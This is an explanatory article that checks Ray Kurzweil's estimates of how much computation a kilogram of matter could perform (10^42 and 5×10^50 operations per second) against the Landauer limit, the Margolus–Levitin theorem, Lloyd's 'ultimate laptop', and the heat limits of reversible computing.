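# Kurzweil's estimates of the ultimate physical limits of computation

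## The limits physicists had derived by 2000

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that one kilogram of matter could perform about 10^42 calculations per second in a computer that gives off little heat, and up to about 5×10^50 in a computer running at the limits of physical law. The upper limit mattered to him because he forecast decades of further exponential growth in computing power, which can continue only until computers reach that limit.

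Kurzweil took the larger number from *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), in which Seth Lloyd of MIT asked how powerful a one-kilogram computer could be if it were limited only by the laws of physics. Lloyd drew on forty years of earlier work, including two results that are easy to confuse because both concern energy. The Landauer limit applies to the energy a computer must give off as heat, while the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to the energy it must hold while it works, which it may get back afterwards.

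### Heat: the Landauer limit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer found that a computer must release a certain minimum of heat only when it loses information. The mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly guessed in the 1950s that this minimum applied to every logical operation.

Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pictured a bit as a particle that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. To set the bit to 1, someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it up the hill and brake it on the way down, recovering all the energy used in the push. If the particle is already on the right, there is nothing to do. But a computer normally applies the same push whatever the bit's value. If that push were frictionless, the process could also run backwards, and a particle at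 rest in the right valley would have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right under the same force. The laws of mechanics allow only one path from a given start, so no single frictionless push can set the bit to 1 from both valleys. A push with friction can, but the friction produces heat.

Erasing a bit that may be 0 or 1, by resetting it to 1, halves its number of possible states. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so the reset lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings, at temperature T, must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is about 2.9×10^-21 joules, so a machine that can shed one watt of heat can erase at most about 3.5×10^20 bits per second.

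This argument does not apply to operations whose input can be worked out from their output. Flipping a bit leaves the number of possible states unchanged, so there is no minimum energy it must dissipate. There is a minimum for erasure and for operations such as AND, which lose part of their input. In 1961 Landauer believed that a useful computer needed such lossy steps, because a machine that kept every intermediate result would fill up with them. Later work on reversible computing showed that it did not need them, and in *Information Is Physical* (1991) Landauer accepted that no step of a computation has to dissipate a minimum amount of energy. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he wrote of the whole field's early efforts that "all of the first answers have been misleading."

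### Speed: from Bremermann to Margolus and Levitin

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit does not limit the speed of a computer that erases nothing. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, made an early attempt to derive a speed limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). A mass m contains at most the energy mc², which he divided into slices of width ΔE, with the presence or absence of each slice representing one bit. On his reading of Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, detecting a slice takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. The machine can therefore process no more than mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4×10^50 for a kilogram. (He rounded up, to 2×10^47 per gram.) A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, would process about 10^93 bits, far fewer than the 10^120 possible move sequences in chess.

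Bremermann called this a conjecture, and critics found faults in it. The most serious is that he took the uncertainty relation to set a minimum time for measuring an energy. Lloyd explains that it does not, and Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had already refuted the idea in 1961. Critics also objected that Bremermann ignored cases where several states share the same energy. And he counted bits sent along channels inside the machine, which are not quite the same as logical steps.

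The relation limits how fast a system can change. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) traces this reading to Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm in 1945. A quantum system needs at least h/(4ΔE) seconds to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty, where ΔE is the spread of the system's energy around its average. The spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays fixed, so this formula alone gives no maximum speed per joule.

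In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting one, however large the spread in its energy.

A quantum state is a superposition of components with definite energies E_n, and the phase of each component rotates E_n/h times per second. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state is the sum of p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), where p_n is the weight of component n and ħ is h/2π. The two states are fully distinguishable when the overlap is zero. To find how soon this can happen, Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0. They set x = E_n t/ħ and took the weighted average over the components. The averages of the cosine and sine are both zero, because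 they are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap (up to a sign). This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy, so t ≥ h/4E.

Planck's constant, h, is 6.626×10^-34 joule-seconds, so a system with one joule of energy can change state at most 4/h, or about 6×10^33, times per second. This limit applies to a system that alternates between two states, like a bit that flips and flips back. For a system with energy E that cycles steadily through N distinct states, each step takes at least (N−1)/N times h/2E. That minimum is h/4E when N = 2 and approaches h/2E as N grows, so a long run of distinct states has half the maximum rate, about 3×10^33 changes per second for each joule.

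*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) points out that a reversible device can recover these joules, so the theorem sets no minimum on the energy an operation uses up.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary computer of one kilogram and one litre, which he named the "ultimate laptop". He assumed that every bit of its mass-energy is available for logic:

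E = mc² = 8.9874×10^16 joules

Maximum rate = 2E/πħ = 4E/h = 5.4258×10^50 operations per second

An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit, which is far less work than multiplying two numbers. Current values of the constants change only the last digit of Lloyd's figure, to 5.4256. His limit is exactly four times Bremermann's mc²/h, and its derivation is sounder. It assumes operations that flip between two states; for operations that cycle through many states, Lloyd halves the rate.

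Running many gates in parallel does not raise the limit. If N gates share the energy E equally, each can perform at most 4E/(hN) operations per second, so the maximum total is still 4E/h. The total stays the same because a gate's maximum speed is proportional to its energy. If speed grew only as the square root of energy, dividing the energy among more gates would increase the total.

Lloyd calculated the memory limit from entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. He treated the litre as a box of pure light holding all 9×10^16 joules. Light at that energy density has a temperature of 5.87×10^8 K and an entropy of 4E/3T, or 2.04×10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.13×10^31 bits. Other kinds of particle would add little, because even multiplying the number of particle species by 10,000 raises the entropy only tenfold. With all its memory in use,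 the laptop performs roughly 10^19 operations per bit per second, and each bit flips about ten billion times while a light signal crosses the machine.

Lloyd wrote that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits, however ingenious computer designers become. The laptop must turn all its matter into energy to use its full memory, and it would then resemble a thermonuclear explosion as it ran. In the interview *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, Lloyd (2001) compared the energy to about a week's output from all the world's nuclear power plants and spoke of "relatively severe packaging problems". His calculation also assumes complete control over every particle, which he called possible in principle but certainly impossible in current practice. His estimate of the heat from correcting errors suggested running the laptop well below the maximum.

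Lloyd pointed out, however, that the quantum logic gates of his day already ran at the maximum rate the theorem allows for the energy in their interactions. They were slow because that energy was minute. Nearly all the energy in a quantum computer, as in an ordinary laptop, is locked up in the mass of its particles.

The same paper contains a second, much less famous estimate for a computer that leaves its matter intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter holds on the order of 10^25 atomic nuclei. The estimate assumes that each nucleus registers one bit and that the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons do the logic. Those forces allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. By the theorem, a rate of 10^15 per second requires at least h×10^15/4, or 1.7×10^-19 joules, per nucleus, which is about one electronvolt, the energy of a chemical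 bond. The kilogram would need to hold at least some 1.7 million joules in its logic, less than a kilogram of TNT releases. So 10^40 operations per second is roughly the most the theorem allows for matter running on chemical rather than nuclear energy.

Lloyd saw a different obstacle here, which is getting data in and out. He reckoned that reading and rewriting 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take about 10,000 years. (A single pass takes 10^11 seconds, which is nearer 3,000 years, but the difficulty is the same.)

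### Does energy alone cap computing speed?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how many fully distinguishable states a system can pass through per second. This limits the speed of computing only if each logical operation must take the system to a new such state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption can fail.

Stephen Jordan, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, started from an old design of Richard Feynman's in which a counter drives the computation. The counter is like a bead on a notched wire. When the bead moves forward one notch, the machine applies the next gate of the program; when it moves back, the machine undoes that gate. Because the bead is quantum, it can be a wave spread over many notches. Jordan made the wave about G notches wide, where G is the number of gates in the program, and added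 a stretch of blank notches at each end of the wire. At the start, the whole wave lies on the first blank stretch, so no gate has acted. It then slides along the wire until it lies on the last blank stretch, when every gate has acted.

The machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states during a run, whether the program has a hundred gates or a billion. The wave is so broad that it also has very little energy. In suitable units, its energy shrinks as 1/G², where G is the number of gates in the program, while the number of gates executed per second shrinks only as 1/G. The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit.

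Jordan still thought it unlikely that computers can be infinitely fast. In the scheme above, a longer program runs on less energy but not at a higher speed. Unlimited speed at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between qubits (quantum bits), and he left open whether a limit on those forces would be enough to restore a cap on speed. He also did not know whether such a machine could tolerate noise.

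He did identify a finite density of information and a finite signal speed as assumptions that would together restore a limit. If each unit of volume holds at most ρ qubits and signals travel no faster than v, a gate between neighbouring qubits takes at least about ρ^(−1/3)/v, the distance between them divided by the signal speed.

The 2.13×10^31 bits in Lloyd's ultimate laptop, packed into a litre, sit about 3.6×10^-12 metres apart. Light crosses that gap in 1.2×10^-20 seconds, so by this formula the bits together could perform around 2×10^51 operations per second. That is within a factor of four of Lloyd's figure, about as close as a formula without exact constants can get. The cap is looser for ordinary matter. The 10^25 nuclei in a litre are some 5×10^-10 metres apart, which allows roughly 6×10^42 operations per second, several hundred times Lloyd's 10^40. Jordan's objection therefore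 weakens the derivation of 5.4×10^50 more than the number itself, at least if one accepts Lloyd's estimate of how much information a litre can hold.

The theorem itself is not in dispute. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) treats it as a fundamental bound and works out exactly which systems reach it. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) still use it to limit the number of operations in a time t to at most 2Et/πħ, and do not address Jordan's objection. They add that correcting errors requires a supply of clean bits that grows with the length of the computation, however low the error rate. A companion paper, *Natural Intelligence* (2025), uses the same physics to estimate how much information living things process.

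*Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) is more careful about the step from states to operations. It applies the Landauer limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem to a conventional computer searching a list. For one kind of quantum search, in which a system moves gradually from a fixed starting state to the answer, it finds that the theorem gives no strict bound, because the system reaches a distinguishable state only once in the run.

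## How Kurzweil reached 10^42 in 2005, and whether the figure holds

Kurzweil's cold computer, like Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter, leaves its atoms intact and performs logic using the electromagnetic forces between them. Yet Kurzweil estimated 10^42 operations per second, while Lloyd estimated 10^40. The extra factor of 100 comes from one experiment and some rounding up. The experiment does not support that increase, and ordinary matter does not hold enough energy for the higher rate.

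### The argument from a rock

The number comes from a passage in chapter 3 called "How Smart Is a Rock?", which Kurzweil wrote mainly to make computing without heat seem plausible. A one-kilogram rock looks inert, but its 10^25 or so atoms are, in his description, constantly sharing electrons, changing the spins of particles and generating electromagnetic fields. He counts this activity as computation, though of a kind that nobody has organised. The estimate then takes two multiplications:

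10^25 atoms × about 100 bits per atom = 10^27 bits

10^27 bits × 10^15 changes of state per bit per second = 10^42 changes of state per second

He calls each change a calculation. He reasons that if engineers arranged the particles for a purpose, the same kilogram would be a computer with 10^27 bits of memory and a speed of 10^42 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's source gave 1,024 bits for 19 hydrogen atoms, or 54 bits each. That makes 5.4×10^26 bits for the rock, which he rounded up generously to "at least" 10^27. Later in the chapter, when he compares the rock with a brain, he explains the same 10^27 as one bit per atom, which would be 10^25. He gives no source for the 10^15, but Lloyd gives the same number for the same forces.

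Physicists do talk about rocks in this way. Lloyd and Ng, in *Black Hole Computers* (2004), include them among the things that "register and process information". Kurzweil doesn't claim that the rock is useful. He suggests that dropping it to time a fall might count as 1 cps, or 10^-42 of its capacity. Calling each change a calculation is harder to justify, since he mentions in the same chapter that multiplying two numbers digitally takes thousands of transistors.

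Kurzweil wrote that with reversible computing, low error rates and a tolerable amount of heat, a kilogram should reach between 10^42 and 10^50 cps. The upper figure is that of Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Kurzweil left the technical issues between the two figures outside the scope of the chapter, but he expected a civilisation that has reached 10^42 to use its vast intelligence to find a way to 10^43, then 10^44, and to get very close to the limit. The one concrete design he describes nearby, a mechanical nanocomputer by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, runs at 10^21 cps in a cubic centimetre, so a litre of them would reach 10^24 cps.

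In his account of the upper figure, Kurzweil gives Lloyd's formula as πE/h instead of 4E/h. With the energy rounded to 10^17 joules, as in his note 59, his version gives 4.8×10^50 operations per second, compared with Lloyd's 5.4×10^50. Both round to 5×10^50.

### How many bits can an atom hold?

The figure of 54 bits per atom goes back to an experiment at the University of Oklahoma. Khitrin, Ermakov and Fung stored a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots in a liquid crystal, as described in *NMR molecular photography* (2002). Each molecule of the crystal contains 19 hydrogen atoms, and the nucleus of each atom is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field, a proton has two distinguishable states, along the field and against it. Radio waves of the right frequency disturb the protons, which then give off a faint radio signal that nuclear magnetic resonance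 (NMR) measures. Because the 19 protons in a molecule act on one another, they respond across a band of frequencies about 25 kilohertz wide.

To write the picture, the chemists sent a one-second radio pulse that could hold 1,024 frequencies, 20 hertz apart. Each frequency stood for one dot, and they left out those for white dots. A second pulse, a twentieth of a second long, contained the 32 frequencies of a single row, and the sample's response had high peaks where the dots were dark. Shifting the second pulse by 20 hertz gave the next row. The signal faded in about a tenth of a second, so the chemists had to rewrite the picture for every reading. They took 512 readings per row, or about 16,000 for the whole picture.

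All of this work used a bulk sample containing an enormous number of molecules. Khitrin and colleagues nevertheless held that each molecule stored the whole image. Rapid motion cancels out the forces between molecules, so each one responds to the pulses separately and in the same way. On this view, the large sample only strengthens the signal and suppresses quantum fluctuations. New Scientist's *Digital image stored in single molecule* (2002) reported that a lone molecule could store at least 1,024 bits, though it quoted Fung calling the work "a very, very first step". Kurzweil's website, now The Kurzweil Library, ran an item under the same headline a day later, and the book cites the New Scientist story.

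The programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney saw the problem on the day the story came out. In a mailing-list post, *1024 bits stored in a single molecule?* (Finney, 2002), he compared the protons to polarised light. A photon can have any of infinitely many polarisations, but measuring it yields only one bit. If every photon in a laser beam has the same polarisation, one can measure the angle precisely because there are so many copies. The Oklahoma chemists could likewise read 1,024 bits only because they had a huge number of molecules in the same state.

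The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more than n bits from n two-state quantum systems, even though describing their state can take a vast quantity of numbers. The limit for 19 protons is therefore 19 bits. They have 2^19 fully distinguishable states, about half a million, while there are 2^1024 possible pictures. Even the best measurement on a single molecule would identify the right picture with a probability of at most 2^19/2^1024, less than one in 10^302.

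The molecules in the experiment carried far less than 19 bits each. At room temperature the protons are split almost evenly between their two states, with an imbalance p of hf/2kT, or about 3.3×10^-5 at the 400 megahertz the chemists used. Radio pulses can rearrange this slight order but not increase it. The order amounts to p²/(2 ln 2) bits per proton, or 1.5×10^-8 bits per molecule, so at least 70 billion molecules had to contribute to the picture.

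Hydrogen is also a favourable case for storing bits in nuclei, whereas fewer than one nucleus in fifty in a quartz rock has any spin. If each atom somehow holds one bit, the kilogram holds 10^25 bits. Kurzweil's second multiplication then gives 10^40 changes per second, which is Lloyd's figure.

Kurzweil thought 10^27 bits conservative, partly because the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had put the potential storage capacity of a hydrogen atom at about four million bits. He cites Sandberg (1999), *The physics of information processing superobjects*. The number is almost certainly the atom's Bekenstein bound, an upper limit on the information in a region of given size and mass, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in his work on black holes. Sandberg (2001) gives the bound as I ≤ kMR, where M is the mass, R is the radius and k is 2.58×10^43 bits per metre per kilogram. A hydrogen atom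 has a mass of 1.67×10^-27 kilograms and a radius of roughly 10^-10 metres, which gives 4.3 million bits.

No atom can exceed that limit, and there is no reason to think one can come near it. The formula uses the whole mass of the atom, nearly all of which is in the proton and inaccessible to chemistry. If every atom in a kilogram of liquid hydrogen held 4.3 million bits, the total would be 2.6×10^33 bits, about sixty times what Lloyd's formula allows for a kilogram of pure light in the same 14 litres. Robert Freitas, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), applied the bound to a carbon atom and got about 10^8 bits, but added that this is probably at least 100 times too high.

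Burkhead (1996), in *cramming megabytes into a hydrogen atom*, quotes Sandberg calling the bound "very loose" and marvelling at what it would allow. Sandberg (2002), in the post *Re: Hole in a box*, used a working figure for molecular storage of 10^24 bits per kilogram, a thousandth of Kurzweil's 10^27. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of class notes based on Sandberg's 1999 paper, gives 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre for ordinary matter, which is also 10^24 bits per kilogram at the density of water.

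### Does a kilogram hold enough energy?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem implies that a system that changes state 10^42 times per second must have at least h×10^42/4 joules of energy above its lowest possible energy. For a one-kilogram computer, that is 1.7×10^8 joules, about the energy released by 40 kilograms of TNT. If the computer has 10^25 atoms, this is about 100 electronvolts per atom, whereas the energy of a chemical bond is a few electronvolts.

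Diamond is among the most strongly bound solids, and separating a kilogram of it into single atoms takes only about 6×10^7 joules. A kilogram of diamond with that much energy in its logic would be about to vaporize, and it could still change state at most 3.6×10^41 times per second. Kurzweil's figure of 10^42 is about three times higher.

Lloyd's 10^40 needs a hundredth of the energy because he assigned one bit to each atom. Kurzweil assigned a hundred bits to each atom and assumed that each would still flip 10^15 times per second, which under the theorem requires a hundred times the energy. An atom with one electronvolt for logic can flip one bit about 10^15 times per second, or a hundred bits about 10^13 times each, for the same total.

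Kurzweil's estimate also multiplies the supposed memory of the nuclei by the speed of the electrons. The 10^15 figure is a speed for electrons and chemical energies, but the bits in the Oklahoma experiment were proton spins. The forces between those spins are so weak that they correspond to frequencies of 25 kilohertz at most. At that frequency, Lloyd's formula for a logic operation between two spins gives around 10^5 operations per second.

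Each tenfold gain in speed between 10^42 and 10^50 changes per second also requires ten times as much energy in the kilogram. Chemical energy is too small to reach even 10^42. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases 8×10^13 joules, which would allow about 5×10^47 changes per second, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases 6×10^14 joules, which would allow about 4×10^48. To reach 10^50, the computer would have to use nearly a fifth of its mass as energy. Kurzweil pictured engineers improving a cold computer step by step, but by 10^43 they would already need a way to compute with nuclear energy, and the machine would no longer be ordinary solid matter.

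Because of Jordan's objection, a shortage of energy does not strictly rule out 10^42 operations per second. Kurzweil's number is also below the alternative limit of about 6×10^42, which is based on signal speed and the density of information.

Jordan's designs, however, would not get a kilogram of matter to Lloyd's 10^40 operations per second. Even in the faster of the two, forces of a fixed strength produce a constant number of gates per second, however long the program is. For chemical forces of about one electronvolt, that is roughly 10^15 per machine, so reaching 10^40 would take about 10^25 machines. A kilogram with one qubit per atom has room for far fewer, because each machine needs a clock with at least one qubit for every gate in its program. (Jordan can shorten the clock, but then each interaction has to join more qubits at once, and he left open whether those qubits could all be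 close together.)

### What a real rock does

Kurzweil's argument about the rock counts changes of state, which the theorem limits whether or not Jordan's objection holds. For example, one mole of quartz (60 grams) at room temperature holds about 6.9 kilojoules more than it would at absolute zero. That is 1.15×10^5 joules per kilogram, enough for at most 7×10^38 changes of state per second. Kurzweil's 10^42 is about 1,400 times higher.

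Much of the activity he describes does not count as change in this sense. Nearly all the electrons in quartz are in their lowest energy state, and Margolus and Levitin point out that an isolated atom with an exactly defined energy never passes into a distinguishable state, even though its electrons are usually pictured as moving. The change in a rock at room temperature is mostly the vibration of its atoms.

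The rock's entropy gives an upper estimate of its memory, by the method Lloyd used for the ultimate laptop. A mole of quartz at room temperature has an entropy of 41.5 joules per kelvin, or 690 per kilogram. Dividing the figure per kilogram by k ln 2 gives 7×10^25 bits, or between two and three for each of the kilogram's 3×10^25 atoms. This total already includes the atomic positions and motions that Kurzweil hoped to use for extra storage, to the extent that heat excites them at room temperature. Lloyd showed that temperature determines how fast each bit can change. At room temperature the rate is about 10^13 times per second, and the rock would have to be hotter to reach 10^15.

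| One kilogram of | Bits | Changes per bit per second | Changes per second | Energy needed or held (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 10^27 | 10^15 | 10^42 | 1.7×10^8 |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^40 | 1.7×10^6 |
| Quartz at room temperature | 7×10^25 | 10^13 | 7×10^38 | 1.15×10^5 |

Even the quartz figures overstate the rock's capacity as a computer, because entropy counts every microscopic arrangement, including those that nobody can set or read. Scientific American's *Information in the Holographic Universe* gives the example of a silicon chip that stores a gigabyte of data, or about 10^10 bits, but has a thermodynamic entropy of about 10^23 bits at room temperature.

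## Whether so much computing could be done without heat

If each of Kurzweil's 10^42 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram computer would give off at least 2.9×10^21 watts of heat, more than 16,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To stay cold, it would therefore have to erase almost no bits. Kurzweil argued in chapter 3 that this is possible because a computer can compute in steps that it can undo.

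### Computing without erasing

The theory behind this argument is sound. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, proved in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. In his method, the computer runs the program forward, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backward, which makes the memory for intermediate results blank again. Only the input and the answer remain, and the computer has erased nothing.

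In the early 1980s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described logic gates that work reversibly. The Toffoli gate, which Lloyd also uses as his example, takes three bits. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, so 1,1,0 becomes 1,1,1 and 1,0,0 stays the same. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate keeps both inputs, and applying it again turns 1,1,1 back into 1,1,0. With other starting values it can also perform NOT or copy a bit, so Toffoli gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

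Reversible computing requires extra steps or extra memory. Two ordinary gates can find the AND of three bits, a, b and c. A reversible circuit uses one Toffoli gate to write "a AND b" on a spare bit, a second to combine the spare bit with c, and a third to return the spare bit to 0. For a long program, Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps but needs enough memory to store every intermediate result.

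In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by repeating work. If a program is divided into 1,024 stretches, the computer needs to store only 11 snapshots at a time, instead of one for each stretch, as long as it keeps clearing old ones by running stretches backward. It then has to run 3^10, or 59,049, stretches in all, about 58 times as many as the original program.

Kurzweil was more optimistic about the overhead of reversible computing. He cited Fredkin's view that a computer made of reversible gates could be at least 99 percent as efficient as one made of ordinary gates. *RENESIS* (2026) presents software that turns ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. For each circuit, the software compares the overhead from spare bits, leftover outputs and backward steps with the energy the circuit recovers.

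In note 56 to chapter 3, Kurzweil also cites three papers on energy-saving circuits, one from 1985 and two from 1993. Lloyd wrote in 2000 that working circuits of this kind gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

Kurzweil acknowledged that some heat would remain. Sending an answer out of the computer takes energy for each bit, though he expected answers to be short compared with the computation needed to find them. Correcting errors also uses energy, and this is the larger problem.

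### Why a rock stays cool

Kurzweil used the example of a rock to make computing without heat seem plausible. But a rock gives off no net heat because it is at the same temperature as its surroundings, so it absorbs as much as it emits. Its atoms move at random, so none of its states is an error that has to be corrected.

A computer has to pass through one particular sequence of states. Lloyd says that while the ultimate laptop computes, its actual state must be completely determined, with zero entropy, and it must be insulated from everything its operator cannot control. A rock at room temperature, by contrast, has as much entropy as its energy allows. If engineers stored data in the rock's atoms, the jostling that Kurzweil counts as computation would scramble the data.

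Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table, which would run without a power supply. The balls represent bits, and their collisions with one another and with fixed walls perform the logic. Bennett calculated that even if one could build it perfectly, tidal forces from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, quotes this result and considers whether extreme cold could protect a computer from such noise. In a superconductor, many particles settle into their lowest energy state, where heat barely disturbs them. But a system in its lowest state doesn't change, so it has to leave that state to compute, which makes it vulnerable to noise again.

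### One error in ten billion

Kurzweil's own example was an error rate of one per 10^10 operations. He noted that this would cut the energy requirement by a factor of 10^10 without eliminating it. He did not work out what would be left at 10^42 operations per second. If each correction erases one bit at room temperature, the least possible heat is:

10^42 operations per second × 10^-10 errors per operation = 10^32 errors per second

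10^32 errors per second × 2.9×10^-21 joules = 2.9×10^11 watts

That is the output of about 290 large power stations from one kilogram, enough to vaporize a kilogram of diamond in a fifth of a millisecond.

A cold computer might reasonably give off 1 kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. At room temperature this allows 3.5×10^23 erasures per second, and the maximum speed depends on how often the computer has to erase a bit:

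| One bit erased per | Maximum operations per second at 1 kilowatt |
|---|---|
| 1 operation | 3.5×10^23 |
| 10^10 operations | 3.5×10^33 |
| 3×10^18 operations | 10^42 |

A stored bit could have an error rate below one in 3×10^18. The chance that heat carries it over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier of 43 kT is enough. At room temperature that is 1.1 electronvolts, about a quarter of the energy of a strong chemical bond. Errors made while switching a bit are harder to avoid, and Kurzweil mentioned that they become more common as a computer runs faster.

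Lloyd found the same difficulty in the ultimate laptop. He supposed that it disposes of erroneous bits by radiating them away at its working temperature of 5.87×10^8 K. A one-litre cube could radiate about 7×10^40 bits per second, so the laptop would overheat unless its error rate were below roughly one in 10^10. Even then, energy would have to flow through it at 4.04×10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. (Lloyd's rate per square metre is six times what his formula gives, but he multiplies it by the area of one face of the cube instead of six, so the two slips cancel.)

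### Speed, heat and surface

Even a reversible circuit that makes no errors loses some energy, and it loses more the faster it runs. A conventional chip stores a 1 by charging a tiny capacitance C to a voltage V. Because it connects the full voltage at once, it turns ½CV² into heat while charging, and the same amount again when it later discards the charge. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, so that only a small voltage difference drives the current, and afterwards it returns most of the charge to the supply. If the rise takes a time τ and the wiring has resistance R, the current is CV/τ and the heat is:

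(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) × CV²

Running the circuit at half speed halves the heat per operation. Since the circuit also performs half as many operations per second, its power consumption falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising application because AI computations already run on many processors at once.

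Other designs might conceivably escape this trade-off. Michael Frank had analysed it in his doctoral thesis at MIT, but he and Karpur Shukla were still planning how to find the minimum heat at a given speed when they wrote *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021). In *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022), Hannah Earley, then a mathematician at Cambridge, proved that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings gives off heat per operation in proportion to its speed. The surroundings keep disturbing the computer, which has to correct the damage and expel the resulting entropy. If the disturbance is weak, very frequent checks can suppress errors, but the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how frequent the checks can be. If it is strong, the best arrangement is a large number of small, slow units. In both cases the computer's maximum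 speed grows only as the square root of the product of its heat output and its energy.

The heat also has to escape through the computer's surface. For a given technology, each square metre can carry away only a limited amount, while the number of components grows with the volume. Cooling fins do not remove this limit in the long run, because their heat still has to cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine. Earley calculated that a conventional spherical computer with ten times the radius can be 100 times as fast, and that in a large enough one only a thin outer layer can compute at all. A reversible computer with ten times the radius can be about 316 times as fast, although each part runs at less than a third of its former speed. Only a reversible computer at absolute zero could speed up in proportion to its volume, by a factor of 1,000.

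At Kurzweil's error rate, his one-kilogram computer would give off 2.9×10^11 watts of heat. If the computer were a one-litre cube, the heat leaving its surface would be about 75,000 times as intense as the radiation at the surface of the Sun.

Earley's formula for the weakly disturbed case gives a rough maximum speed for the same kilogram at 1 kilowatt. Kurzweil's 10^27 bits, each flipping 10^15 times per second, need an energy ε of about one electronvolt per bit, for a total E of 1.7×10^8 joules. If every bit feels the full noise of room temperature and the heat output is P, then:

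Maximum rate ≈ ε/(2πkT√(ln 2)) × √(P/kT × E/h)

≈ 7.6 × √(2.4×10^23 × 2.5×10^41) ≈ 2×10^33 operations per second

This figure is about 500 million times less than 10^42. Better shielding would raise it, but reaching 10^42 would require reducing the noise affecting the bits to the level expected at less than a millionth of a kelvin. Earley also doubts that a large machine could stay in the weakly disturbed regime, since it would have to check itself as a single unit or keep all its parts thermally isolated from one another.

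### A sugar cube and a planet

Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer has a trillion processors in a cubic centimetre. It computes by sliding tiny spring-loaded rods, which return to their original positions after each calculation and so undo the intermediate steps. Kurzweil says nothing about the heat it would give off at 10^21 cps, but in *Nanosystems* (1992) Drexler expected about 10^16 instructions per second per watt, or 100 kilowatts for the cubic centimetre. He proposed to remove the heat by pumping coolant through the computer.

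Each instruction would thus release 10^-16 joules, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. An instruction involves many logical steps, so the machine would be very efficient. A litre of such machines would still give off 100 megawatts of heat. At the same efficiency, a computer running at 10^42 instructions per second would need 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both numbers in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), which argues that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of simulated minds. He described Drexler's machine as the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply. He also cited a rough estimate, from a working paper by Robert Bradbury, of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. If the planet is Jupiter, that is about 5×10^14 operations per second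 per kilogram. Kurzweil's figure is about 2×10^27 times higher.

Even a solid sphere the size of Jupiter, computing at 10^42 instructions per second with Drexler's efficiency, would have to glow at about 13,000 K to shed its heat, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. At room temperature it could radiate only 2.8×10^19 watts, or 2.8×10^-23 joules per operation. That is a hundredth of the Landauer limit, so at least 99 in 100 operations would have to erase nothing. A one-kilogram computer running at the same rate on 1 kilowatt could use only 10^-39 joules per operation.

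### Reversible chips by 2026

The most advanced reversible chip with published measurements is Ice River, made by Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded and where Frank works. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an oscillating on-board power supply that takes energy back from the circuit after each step. In an August 2025 test, it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

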